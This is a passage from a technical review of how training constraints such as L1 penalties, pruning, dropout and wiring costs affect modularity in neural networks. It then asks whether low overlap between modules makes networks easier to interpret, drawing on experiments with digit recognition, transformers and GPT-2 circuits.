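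By this measure, the L1 penalty increased specialization substantially. At the last checkpoint, after 5,000 passes through the training data, the median M in the deepest hidden matrix was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 at strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5. Doubling the strength to 10 gave 0.874, so the effect had leveled off. At strength 5, the median rose gradually from 0.516 at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 passes. These medians come from the gradient-based estimate of the scores. With ablation scores, M also rose between strengths 0 and 5 in the second and third hidden matrices and then leveled off.

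The comparison between strengths 0 and 1 is the most useful because the masks contained similar fractions of the weights, so mask size can't explain why M rose from 0.277 to 0.481. At strength 5, the masks were much smaller, so it is harder to tell how much of the further increase came from the remaining weights being organized differently. The cut-off may have made the unpenalized networks look more specialized than they were, since a weight that just misses the mask for a second rule appears to serve only the first. This would make the reported effect too small.

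The weights closest to the input stayed comparatively unspecialized at every penalty strength, even though each received about 21 times as much penalty as a weight between two hidden layers. Their penalty was larger because Shi and colleagues averaged it within each matrix, and the first matrix has only 4,200 weights.

A more likely reason is the weights' distance from the outputs, which are separate for each rule. A weight into the third hidden layer can affect the outputs through only one neuron. If L1 removes that neuron's connections to all outputs except those for one rule, every weight into the neuron has z = 1. A weight into the first hidden layer affects the outputs through many later neurons, so it can remain important to several rules even if each of those neurons serves only one. Shi and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that successive layers transform the inputs in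 ways that make the effects of different tasks easier to separate. They support it with a proof that, in linear models, L1 finds the right weights for each task if the relevant and irrelevant inputs are distinguishable enough, but they present the explanation only as a possible interpretation of what happens in the trained networks.

The L2 networks had larger masks than the L1 networks, lower M in the deeper layers, and modules that worked less well alone. The square-root penalty gave results similar to those of L1. But all three penalties used the same strength coefficient, and at equal coefficients L2 pushes a weight of 0.05 toward zero only one-tenth as hard as L1 does. Showing that L2 can't produce the same specialization would require testing several L2 strengths and comparing the networks at matched accuracy.

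Shi and colleagues also tested whether the masks are sufficient by keeping only the weights selected for one rule and setting all others to zero. Without a penalty, the remaining network lost part of its accuracy on that rule. With a penalty of strength 1, it was substantially more accurate with a mask of similar size, and at strength 5, it came close to the full network's accuracy with a much smaller mask. In their main demonstration, which used a penalty, accuracy on the other rules fell.

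Shi and colleagues count correct digits rather than fully correct answers. Guessing gets about half of the binary digits right, so the drop on other rules can look smaller than it is. If the full network gets 90% of the digits right, guessing still reaches 0.56 of that accuracy, so the gap between a module's own rule and the others could be at most about 0.44 rather than 1.

Similarly selective masks appeared in networks trained on logical operations, in networks that did arithmetic on images of digits, and in a small transformer, which suggests that task-selective modules occur in more than one setting. These experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of the penalty, because Shi and colleagues varied its strength and form only in the feedforward network on binary arithmetic.

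In a final experiment, they connected modules in new ways without retraining. They fed a and the output of the a + b module into the multiplication module, so that the two modules together computed a(a + b). At penalty strengths 5 and 10, the combination did at least as well as the full network on the same rule. The penalty was not necessary for this reuse, but without it the modules were much larger.

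### Dropout and pruning

Filan and colleagues studied how dropout and pruning affect structural modules. Their measure uses only the sizes of the weights, so it describes connectivity and gives no direct information about which neurons serve which task.

They treat the network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm called spectral clustering divides the neurons into 12 clusters with as little connection strength as possible between them. The quality of the division is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

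n-cut = Σ over clusters of (connection strength leaving the cluster / total connection strength of the cluster's neurons)

A lower n-cut means more clearly separated clusters. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, so an n-cut of 9 means an average of 75%.

A low n-cut may reflect only how many strong and weak weights the network has, since a few strong weights among many weak ones can form clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut each time. Shuffling keeps the same weights but changes which neurons they connect. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled networks, its clusters depend on how training arranged the weights.

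In the main experiment, they trained feedforward networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognize handwritten digits, with five runs per condition. They measured each network before and after pruning 90% of its weights:

| Training | Pruned? | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Runs with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or dropout | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
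| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| No penalty or dropout | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut in every condition except L1. Much of this reduction also appeared in the shuffled networks, so it came partly from having fewer weights. Dropout increased the gap between the trained and shuffled networks, especially after pruning, when it was 0.9 with dropout and 0.3 without. Dropout also made networks more modular by the measures of Lange and colleagues, which are based on neurons' responses and effects. Still, the clusters are far from separate, since an n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70% of a cluster's connection strength leads to other clusters.

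Before pruning, the L1 networks had the lowest n-cut of the four, but shuffling their weights gave much lower values, so the trained arrangement was less clustered than a random one. Without this baseline, the low n-cut could be mistaken for evidence that L1 makes networks modular. The shuffled values are probably lower because L1 leaves a few strong weights, which can form small isolated groups when scattered at random. In a working network, those weights have to link up to carry information from the input to the output.

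This is consistent with the finding that L1 made weights more selective for particular rules. A network can have weights that each serve one task without having groups of neurons that connect mainly to each other. The four-neuron network, for example, had two functional modules and no structural ones. The digit networks also had only one task.

The L2 rows exclude networks with an n-cut close to zero. L2 occasionally produced these, apparently because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues considered them unrepresentative and retrained until they no longer occurred.

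The effects of dropout and pruning also depended on the architecture. Among small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to different parts of an image, no pruned network was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, with or without dropout. A larger convolutional network trained on color photographs was more clusterable than its shuffled versions when trained with both dropout and pruning, with an n-cut of 6.34 compared with 7.98 after shuffling. With pruning alone, its n-cut was 8.13, compared with 3.60 after shuffling.

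Filan and colleagues tested whether pruning creates clusters even when a network learns nothing by training networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning, their average n-cut was no lower than that of their shuffles (9.34 and 9.33). With only 3,000 noise images, networks without dropout memorized all the labels, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, with averages of 8.75 and 9.15. The networks therefore had a lower n-cut than their shuffles only when they learned something, but memorizing random labels was enough.

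They also produced clusters by changing the initial weights. They randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten labels, then multiplied the weights between neurons with the same label by 4.6 and all other weights by 0.6. After ordinary training and pruning, the n-cut for digit recognition was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. Because the labels were random, the clusters initially had no relation to the problem, and the n-cut doesn't measure whether they later acquired distinct functions. The method had little effect in convolutional networks.

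### Wiring costs

Shuffling the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, leaves an ordinary network's outputs and its L1 penalty unchanged. Neurons in a brain are different, because longer connections take up more space and energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced a similar cost into artificial networks and called the method brain-inspired modular training. They place the neurons of each layer along a line, stack the lines above one another, and minimize

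prediction error + λ · Σ d·|w|,

where d is the length of the connection with weight w. A smaller term penalizes the constants that neurons add to their inputs. If all connections had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. In one set of experiments, the layers were 2 units wide and 0.1 apart, and length was the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. A connection across the full width of a layer then cost 2.1 per unit of weight, 21 times as much as a connection to the neuron directly above.

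Training changes weights gradually, so two neurons that work together may remain far apart when every small change would make the network worse. Liu and colleagues therefore let important neurons trade places with others in the same layer. Every 200 training steps, they test possible swaps for the neurons with the largest total weights and make the swap that shortens the wiring most. The neurons take their connections with them, so a swap does not change the network's outputs. It also leaves the overlap between functional modules unchanged, because the same neurons still do the same work. Swapping can affect overlap only later in training, by changing how much each connection is penalized for its length.

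Liu and colleagues trained one network to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which have no inputs in common. With the wiring cost and swapping, it split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. On a regression problem, L1 alone gave a sparse network that was not visibly modular, and the wiring cost and swapping together gave a clearer division than either alone. They judged modularity mainly from diagrams of the connections, so their results do not show how much overlap fell or how often the division would recur over many runs.

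Parts that look separate may still depend on each other. A network trained to add two numbers modulo 59 developed three visible branches and was always right with all three intact. Removing one branch reduced accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch, and removing all three reduced it to 1.7%, the level of guessing. When the researchers removed everything else, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the branches contained everything the network needed. But they worked together on one task, apparently by a kind of voting, so it would have been a mistake to count them as three separate functions.

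The wiring penalty usually made the networks slightly less accurate. On digit recognition, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On two of the three formula problems, the prediction error rose about 8- to 11-fold but remained small.

*Growing Brains* extended the method to a recurrent network whose neurons lie on a grid. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained with ordinary L1 also contained groups of neurons with similar functions, but these neurons were scattered over the grid. With the wiring penalty, such neurons were close together and strongly connected. The penalty therefore mainly changed where the functional groups were and how they were wired. These results don't show that different tasks shared fewer neurons, particularly since the penalty also left most of the network inactive.

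Soligo and colleagues used a wiring cost in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn rewards. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and controlled agents moving through small grids. In two environments, one two-dimensional and one three-dimensional, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In a third, it had to reach the correct one of two keys.

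Soligo and colleagues used a penalty that grows with the logarithm of a weight's size and length instead of in direct proportion. Under L1, two weights of 1 have the same total penalty as one weight of 2. Under log(|w| + 1), the two weights have a total penalty of 1.39 and the single weight 1.10, which favors fewer, stronger connections. They also swapped neurons, pruned the network after training, and then trained it further without the penalty.

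The automatic method for finding modules first used an algorithm that groups strongly connected neurons, then merged neighboring groups when this increased the sum of two quantities. One is isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it. The other is how closely the division matches a second one based on which neurons' activations rise and fall together. Averaged over ten runs per penalty strength, both quantities rose as the penalty increased. Part of this increase could come from the networks shrinking, since they had about 90% to 97% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty by the time clear modules appeared.

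The modules corresponded to directions of movement, such as left and right or up and down. Soligo and colleagues tested this by changing all the parameters of one module in example networks:

| Network | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional obstacles | Set one module's parameters to −50 | 83% fewer forward and backward moves |
| Keys, strong penalty | Set one module's parameters to −50 | 95% fewer up and down moves |
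| Keys, weak penalty | Set one module's parameters to −50 | 91% fewer up and down moves |
| Keys, weak penalty | Set the other module's parameters to −50 | 42% fewer left and right moves |

In the obstacle environments, the agent reached the goal less often after such a change, but a larger share of its moves avoided failure, so the intact module could still make sensible decisions about its own direction. Reversing the signs of the parameters did more harm. In the network for the three-dimensional grid, it reduced the success rate by 73%, compared with 36% for setting the parameters to −50, because the agent actively moved the wrong way.

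These interventions show that the modules had different effects on behavior, but they probably overstate how specialized the hidden neurons were. The modules included the output neurons for their own actions, so setting those neurons' parameters to −50 would suppress the actions even if the hidden neurons served every direction equally. Changing only the hidden neurons, and repeating the test in networks trained without the wiring penalty, would give a better estimate of the penalty's effect.

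When modules first appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle environments but by only 0.8% in the environment with keys.

### Limited connections between parts

With a wiring cost, training determines which connections are lost. Béna and Goodman instead fixed the number of connections between two groups of neurons and asked how few there must be before each group specializes in its own digit. In the early version of their work, each group had 100 neurons, so there were 10,000 possible connections in each direction.

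They measured specialization in three ways, because each has a weakness:

- Retraining: they froze the network and retrained only the last layer of one group to name either digit. The group's 100 neurons carry so much information about the image that this works even if their weights are random. The researchers therefore made each group pass its information through five neurons first.
- Weight masks: they searched for the 5% of weights that best identify one digit, then counted what fraction of these weights lay in each group.
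- Correlation: they compared a group's activity on pairs of inputs in which one digit was the same. A specialized group should respond similarly whenever its own digit is unchanged.

Each method gives one value for the group's own digit and one for the other group's digit. Specialization is their difference divided by their sum, as in the fractional task variance.

Specialization, as measured by retraining and correlation, began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained, or about 100 in each direction. When measured with masks, it rose more gradually but stayed low until fewer than about 11% remained. In the later version, specialization likewise rose sharply only when the groups were almost disconnected.

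The groups therefore mixed their functions whenever the wiring allowed it, although the task hardly required mixing. Training rewards only correct answers, so it puts no pressure on a group to ignore extra information about the other digit. This might be why a hard limit on connections has to be so severe. A penalty on connections, by contrast, favors removing even harmless ones.

Of the three measures, the mask-based one comes closest to module overlap, but it measures only whether the weights for a digit lie in the expected group. Two digits could each draw half of their weights from each group without sharing any weights.

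### Where the tasks matter more than the constraint

In the networks studied by Shi and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues, the functions that separated had their own outputs, and the shared weights were near the common inputs. In the reinforcement-learning networks, modules first became independent in the second and third layers of weights, while the first layer still supplied the same inputs to both. Béna and Goodman gave each group its own digit and its own output layer. These studies therefore show what constraints do when the tasks already have separate inputs or outputs. They are less informative about tasks that share both, such as the addition and multiplication problem on which Csordás and colleagues found more shared weights.

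The same wiring penalty that separates independent tasks can also make tasks with common steps share neurons. Liu and colleagues used it to train a network to compute x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One hidden layer ended up with only three active neurons, one for each square, and the outputs reused them. Calculating x₁² in three separate modules would have required more wiring.

Soligo and colleagues found that in the obstacle environments, the modules for different directions became completely independent under a strong penalty. In the environment with keys, both modules kept using the input that identifies the correct key, however strong the penalty was, because the agent needs this information to move in either direction. The same method produced only one module in an agent trained to play Pong, where the paddle moves along a single line.

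Filan and colleagues tested the role of the task more directly by giving networks two small images side by side. In one version, both images showed the same class, so either was enough for the answer. In the other, the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum, which allows it to process the images separately before combining the results. The table shows the n-cut after pruning:

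| Images | Problem | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Both images show the same class | 8.92 | 9.04 |
| Digits | Add the two class numbers | 8.46 | 9.18 |
| Clothing | Both images show the same class | 8.45 | 8.80 |
| Clothing | Add the two class numbers | 8.64 | 9.05 |

For digits, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was six times as large when the network had to add. For clothing, it was only slightly larger, and the n-cut itself was higher. The problems also differed in difficulty (accuracy on clothing fell from about 94% to 72%), so the need for separate processing may not be the only cause.

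Filan and colleagues combined two unrelated tasks, digit recognition and counting vertical lines, and expected a lower n-cut than for either task alone. After pruning, the n-cut for the mixture was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. It rose to 8.26 when digits and lines had different output classes. Separate inputs and outputs therefore do not guarantee more clearly separated connections.

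The task can reverse the apparent effect of a penalty. With L1 and pruning, the networks for digit recognition were far less clusterable than their shuffles. Filan and colleagues also trained five networks with L1 and pruning to calculate 512 polynomials built from the same few terms, such as x² and x²y². All five were more clusterable than every shuffle, with an average n-cut of 6.67 compared with 8.47. Testing only one of these tasks would have led to the wrong general conclusion about L1.

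Changing the importance of a task can also affect specialization, even when the penalty stays the same. Shi and colleagues made errors on one rule count five times as much as errors on the others, again with 30 runs per condition. Emphasizing ab or a(a + b) improved average accuracy on all five rules. Emphasizing a² or b² improved accuracy on that rule but reduced it on the others, and emphasizing a + b reduced accuracy on every rule. Networks trained with emphasis on ab or a(a + b) also had more selective modules, so better performance across tasks did not require less specialization. The modules' relative accuracy on their own rule exceeded their average on the other rules by about 0.16 to 0.19, compared with a much smaller margin when a² or b² was emphasized.

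Evolutionary simulations had already suggested both influences. Shi and colleagues cite Kashtan and Alon's *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), in which modular networks evolved when their goals changed in modular ways, and Clune, Mouret and Lipson's *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), in which selection for lower connection costs had a similar effect. They also describe a study of recurrent networks by Wu, Deng and colleagues, *Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture* (2026), which linked modularity to the demands of the tasks, the network's capacity to represent them, and the way its connections grow. According to Shi and colleagues, reusing the learned pattern of connections with new starting weights helped networks learn, particularly when their capacity was limited. If capacity matters in this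 way, the same penalty could affect a network with spare neurons differently from one with barely enough.

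## Whether low overlap makes a network interpretable

Researchers often try to separate a network's functions in the hope of making it easier to understand. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that interpretability may become much easier if a network can be broken into smaller modules. The argument from low overlap to interpretability needs four premises:

1. The modules are real and stable.
2. Low overlap means that a researcher can study them separately.
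3. Each module is simpler than the whole network.
4. A person can understand a simpler module.

The evidence is fairly good for the first premise and gets thinner down the list.

### Whether the modules are real and stable

Han and colleagues found the same division into four domains in six language models and at several cut-offs, and their ablations supported it. They also read what the models wrote after ablation. Models without the neurons for language tasks made grammatical errors but could largely still reason, while models without the neurons for physical reasoning reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. If removing a set of neurons causes one recognizable kind of error, the set is unlikely to be an artifact of the selection method.

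Algorithms that look for modules without a list of tasks can be less dependable. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested one on networks trained to add numbers modulo a fixed value. These networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. The researchers expected the frequencies to form separate modules because they should interact very little. In one hand-picked network, the modules mostly matched the frequencies after the researchers adjusted a setting of the algorithm. The modules in other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm was unreliable. They could judge its results because they knew roughly what the correct modules were, which is rarely possible with a language model.

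A stable group of neurons might also have no single purpose. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) therefore uses a stricter concept, local specialization, in which particular groups of neurons carry out sub-tasks that a person can understand. In its ideal modular network, the whole task depends on every sub-task, and each group carries out a single sub-task that no other group carries out. The paper also considers whether a group is coherent, meaning roughly that its neurons work on the same thing. It reports that its methods for dividing networks revealed local specialization even without training for modularity, and suggests using these methods to find groups that deserve a closer look.

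These problems don't refute the first premise, because researchers can measure how reliable each module is and study only the reliable ones. Some already measure reliability by comparing halves of the data.

### Whether modules can be studied separately

Two modules can share no neurons and still depend on each other. If all 100 neurons in one module send signals to all 100 neurons in another, there are 10,000 connections between the modules, but their Jaccard index is zero.

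Han and colleagues give an example of why a language model might need such connections. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel can require deduction, an understanding of motives and some physics, as well as parsing the sentence. In their models, only the language neurons had a substantial presence in the early layers. They suggest that these neurons parse the input and that the reasoning neurons work on the result. If so, someone who studied only the reasoning neurons would see signals whose meaning depends on other neurons.

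Researchers can study modules separately only if the modules exchange little information, and overlap doesn't measure how much they exchange. In Béna and Goodman's digit experiments, the two groups needed to exchange only about one bit, so a researcher could take that bit as given while studying either group.

### Training for separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to have few connections between groups of neurons. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k clusters and calculate the clusterability

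C = Σ W² over connections within clusters / Σ W² over all connections

where W is the weight of a connection. C is 1 if there are no connections between clusters, and about 1/k if the weights have nothing to do with the clusters. Suppose a layer has two connections within clusters, each with a weight of 2, and two between clusters, each with a weight of 1. Then C is 8/10, or 0.8. Training minimizes

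prediction error − λ · C,

so a higher λ puts more emphasis on separating the clusters. The paper gives λ as 40 in its description of the method and 20 in its list of settings, and reports that the results were stable across various values.

Ordinary networks scored poorly on this measure. When an algorithm divided a network trained on the CIFAR-10 images into two clusters, C was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. In the language model Pythia-70M, C for four clusters was 0.24, about the random level. Two rounds of training with the new term raised C to 0.97.

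Golechha and colleagues chose these clusters arbitrarily, by cutting each layer into equal-sized blocks. They had tried starting from clusters that an algorithm found, but the advantage disappeared during training. A high C therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the task has four natural parts.

They mostly used four clusters, and trained a feedforward network on handwritten digits, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and Gemma on chemistry questions.

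To find out what each cluster did, they tested whether it was sufficient for a class of inputs by setting all the other clusters to zero, and whether it was necessary by setting only that cluster to zero.

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* that a similar training method gave the CIFAR-10 classes "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". They withdrew that workshop paper in July 2025, saying that some of their interpretations had been incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well, and referred readers to the 2025 paper for corrected results.

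The first version of the 2025 paper, then titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, still claimed that the clusters specialized. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster could recognize trucks on its own, and the network failed on trucks without it. Another cluster mainly recognized ships but also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

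In the revised version, Golechha and colleagues ran the same tests on a network they had not trained for modularity, and its clusters also specialized in particular classes. This isn't very surprising, since four clusters and ten classes make 40 combinations, and any 16 of a layer's 64 neurons will probably matter more to some classes than to others. The earlier version, which lacked this control, had attributed the specialization to modular training.

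| | Workshop paper | First 2025 version | Revised 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters or circuits on CIFAR-10 | Different and disjoint circuits for different classes | Clusters specialize in classes | Clusters specialize in classes, but so do those of an ordinary network |
| Circuit size on CIFAR-10 | Smaller with modular training | Ordinary network's circuits 61.25% larger | Ordinary network's circuits 61.25% larger |
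| Language models | Not part of the reported finding | A single cluster is often enough | No more specialization by task than in ordinary models |
| Overall conclusion | Promising for interpretability | Promising for interpretability | Expected interpretability benefits did not appear |

The evidence that separate clusters specialize was even weaker in the language models. Gemma's clusters hardly specialized by type of chemistry question, with or without modular training, and the modular model performed worse. With only one cluster in a layer turned on, the modular GPT-2 got 80% of the samples wrong, many more than the ordinary version did.

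Another GPT-2 result is hard to use because the revised paper gives opposite interpretations of the same chart. According to the main text, only one or two clusters of the modular model can handle most samples alone, whereas three or four clusters of the ordinary model are often interchangeable. According to an appendix, the chart counts the clusters that fail alone, which would mean that three of the modular model's four clusters often succeed and are largely interchangeable rather than specialized.

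Golechha and colleagues suggest that their clusters might specialize at a level they did not test. Image classes and types of chemistry question are categories people chose, and a network may divide its work differently. But a researcher would have to identify what each cluster does before the clusters could help anyone understand the network.

### Whether each module is simpler

A good mathematical argument supports the third premise. If ten modules in a network of 1,000 neurons share no neurons, they have at most 100 each on average, so the average module is much smaller than the network. This limit doesn't apply to modules that overlap. But it is only a limit on the average, so one module could still have 900 neurons. Even in a small module, the neurons' behavior could be complicated.

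Golechha and colleagues found that the clustered network had the benefit of smaller circuits. To measure the circuit for each class, they removed connections that did not contribute to performance and counted the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average, so the clustered network's were about 38% smaller. They found similar results for handwritten digits.

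They argue that this can't simply be because training removed the connections between clusters, since those connections make up only 0.37% of the network's 271,424 parameters. They count 1,024 of them, but a 64-by-64 layer with four equal clusters has 3,072 such connections, or about 1.1% of the parameters. That share is still small, but cutting a few connections can make many others unnecessary. If a class depends on only one cluster, the circuit for that class no longer needs the 48 neurons that feed the other three. Each of those neurons has 4,096 incoming weights, for a total of 196,608, or 72% of all parameters. A circuit could therefore shrink a great deal without the remaining weights becoming any easier to understand.

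Golechha and colleagues also argue that clusters leave fewer features to search for. Ignoring constants, they estimate that a layer of n neurons can represent about eⁿ nearly perpendicular directions. That is about 6 × 10²⁷ for 64 neurons, but only 4e¹⁶, or about 36 million, for four separate groups of 16. This greatly reduces what the layer could represent, but it doesn't show how many features the layer uses or whether a person would recognize them.

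Golechha and colleagues' modular addition network is a useful test because researchers had already worked out how an ordinary transformer solves that problem. The clustered transformer solved it perfectly with completely separate clusters, and its input weights had a pattern of frequencies similar to the ordinary transformer's. Golechha and colleagues infer that it had learned the same algorithm. They expect the clustered version to be easier to interpret because there are fewer possible circuits to search. That may be true, but researchers understood this algorithm before anyone clustered the network.

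### Sparsity as a common cause

A penalty that removes weights or silences neurons can reduce both overlap and circuit size, even if low overlap does nothing for interpretability. For example, if a penalty shrinks randomly chosen modules from 25% of the neurons to 5%, their expected Jaccard index falls from 0.143 to 0.026. Across a collection of such networks, low overlap would correlate with small modules because the penalty reduced both overlap and module size.

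The constraints researchers use often make modules both smaller and more specialized. As the L1 penalty in Shi and colleagues' experiments became strong, the masks for different rules became more specialized and much smaller. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) uses an L1 penalty on activations specifically to reduce both the number of neurons involved in each class and their unwanted influence on other classes.

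The connection can be less obvious. Gao, Ascoli and Zhao (2019), in *BEAN*, introduced a penalty based on the principle that neurons that wire together should fire together. For each pair of neurons in a layer, it multiplies two quantities:

penalty = similarity of outgoing connections × difference in activity

The similarity is high when both neurons connect strongly to the same neurons in the next layer. Training can reduce the penalty by making the two neurons respond alike, which creates functional clusters, or by weakening their shared connections, which makes the network sparser. Gao, Ascoli and Zhao report that their method produced interpretable clusters and sparse connections. Because the same penalty encourages both, finding them together doesn't show that the clusters made the network more interpretable.

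Sparsity may also make a network easier to interpret without any pressure toward separate modules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights were zero, then pruned them to find circuits for simple tasks. These circuits were smaller than those in dense models with similar performance, and their neurons often corresponded to recognizable concepts. The constraint limited each neuron's connections but did not specify which neurons should serve which task.

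One way to separate sparsity from modularity is to include networks trained with L1 alone. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for the wiring-cost method of Liu and colleagues. He compared five ways of training networks to recognize handwritten digits: with no penalty, with L1, with L1 and a cost on longer connections, with L1 and neuron swapping, and with all three. He then looked for the neurons that detect closed loops by transferring activations from images of 8 to images of 3, and from images of 6 to images of 5.

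Nainani reports that the complete method gave better and sparser circuits, which also took less time to find. But he trained only one network of each kind. He repeated each evaluation 50 times with samples of 500 images, so his confidence intervals show how the results vary between images, not between training runs. Comparing "L1" with "L1 with swapping" gives a rough check on variation between training runs. The two should be equivalent, because swapping neurons makes no difference without a penalty on connection length, so any substantial difference between them would suggest how much results can differ by chance.

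### Separate but opaque, shared but understandable

Low overlap isn't sufficient for interpretability. Suppose a network that nobody understands uses the same 1,000 neurons for tasks A and B. If we copy the network and use the original for task A and the copy for task B, the Jaccard index falls from 1 to 0, but each network is as hard to understand as before.

Pruning whatever each copy's task doesn't need could make both copies simpler. This simplification would come from the pruning rather than the separation, because someone could prune the original for task A alone and get the same result.

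Even a small module may be hard to understand. Ten neurons connected to ten others have 100 weights, which may follow no pattern that a person can describe. A convolutional network, however, can have thousands of neurons that detect the same edge at different positions, and a person can describe them all in one sentence. The best defense of the fourth premise is that smaller modules are usually easier to understand, because researchers can run more experiments on each part. This seems likely when other things are equal, but it means only that small size makes a module more likely to be understood with a given amount of effort.

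Low overlap isn't necessary for interpretability either. In the two-neuron network that stored u and v along rotated directions, both tasks used both neurons, yet a few lines of algebra explained the whole network. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives a more realistic example from GPT-2 Medium.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares two tasks. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must predict "Matthew". Earlier work on a smaller GPT-2 had explained how the model does this. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice, inhibition heads direct attention away from the repeated name, and mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the second task, the model reads a list of three colored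 objects and must name the color of one.

The tasks look different, but their circuits shared 25 of the 32 attention heads found in either one, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would have an index of about 0.04. Both circuits used heads that detect repetition and heads that copy a word. They differed mainly in the middle of the process, where inhibition heads steered the mover heads away from the wrong name in the first task and content gatherer heads steered them toward the right object in the second. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing among three colors. Blocking the same attention in random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

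The shared heads helped explain the model's mistakes. The model answered only 49.6% of the color questions correctly, although it always named one of the three colors. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colors. Based on the first task, they predicted that making these heads attend to the wrong colors would lead the mover heads to select the right one. They adjusted three inhibition heads and one head that suppresses whatever it attends to, and accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colors, as predicted. The adjustment is a demanding test of their explanation, but it isn't a practical way to improve the model because the experimenters had to know the right answer to make it.

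Findings from one task carried over to the other because the tasks shared parts. Merullo and colleagues point out that without such sharing, a researcher with a separate circuit for every task might be no better off than with the full model. Suppose ten tasks use 100 neurons each. If the modules are disjoint, there are 1,000 neurons to explain. If all ten share 60 neurons that do the same job in each task, there are 460.

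Low overlap can hide a shared mechanism. In a preliminary analysis of larger models, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet many of the important heads in GPT-2 XL copied words, and several heads selected for the first task behaved the same way on the second. A researcher who studied the two sets separately could therefore explain the same mechanism twice.

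Understanding doesn't require high overlap either. In another task, the model had to complete a year so that an event would end after it began. Only three of the 18 components in the circuit for this task were also in the circuit for names, but researchers had explained the task in GPT-2 Small as well.

### Independent measures of interpretability

Testing the link requires a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on overlap. There are at least four options:

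| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit size at matched performance | How much someone would have to examine | A small circuit can be opaque |
| Human prediction of behavior | What someone has learned from studying the network | Knowing the task may be enough to predict the output |
| Automated explanation scores | Whether a short description predicts when a neuron is active | An accurate description may say nothing about the neuron's effect |
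| Success of targeted edits | Whether someone can change one behavior and spare others | A list of important neurons may be enough |

Circuit size is the easiest to measure, which probably explains its popularity. Golechha and colleagues call a smaller circuit a proxy for interpretability. Nainani writes that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict its output after various changes, but he measures the circuit's performance and number of connections instead. Comparisons of size have to hold performance constant, because a circuit that preserves 80% of the original accuracy will usually need fewer connections than one that preserves 99%.

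Testing whether people can predict a network's behavior comes closest to this report's definition of interpretability. The test has to include cases that people can't predict just from knowing the task. Anyone who knows that a network adds numbers can predict that it will answer 5 to 2 + 3. Predicting which sums it will get wrong, or what it will answer with a particular neuron removed, requires some knowledge of how it works.

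To compute an automated explanation score, one language model typically reads text that activates a neuron and writes a description. Another model uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and the score is the agreement between the predicted and actual values. This method can score thousands of neurons, but even a neuron with no effect on the output, such as h₅ in the extended four-neuron network, could get a perfect score.

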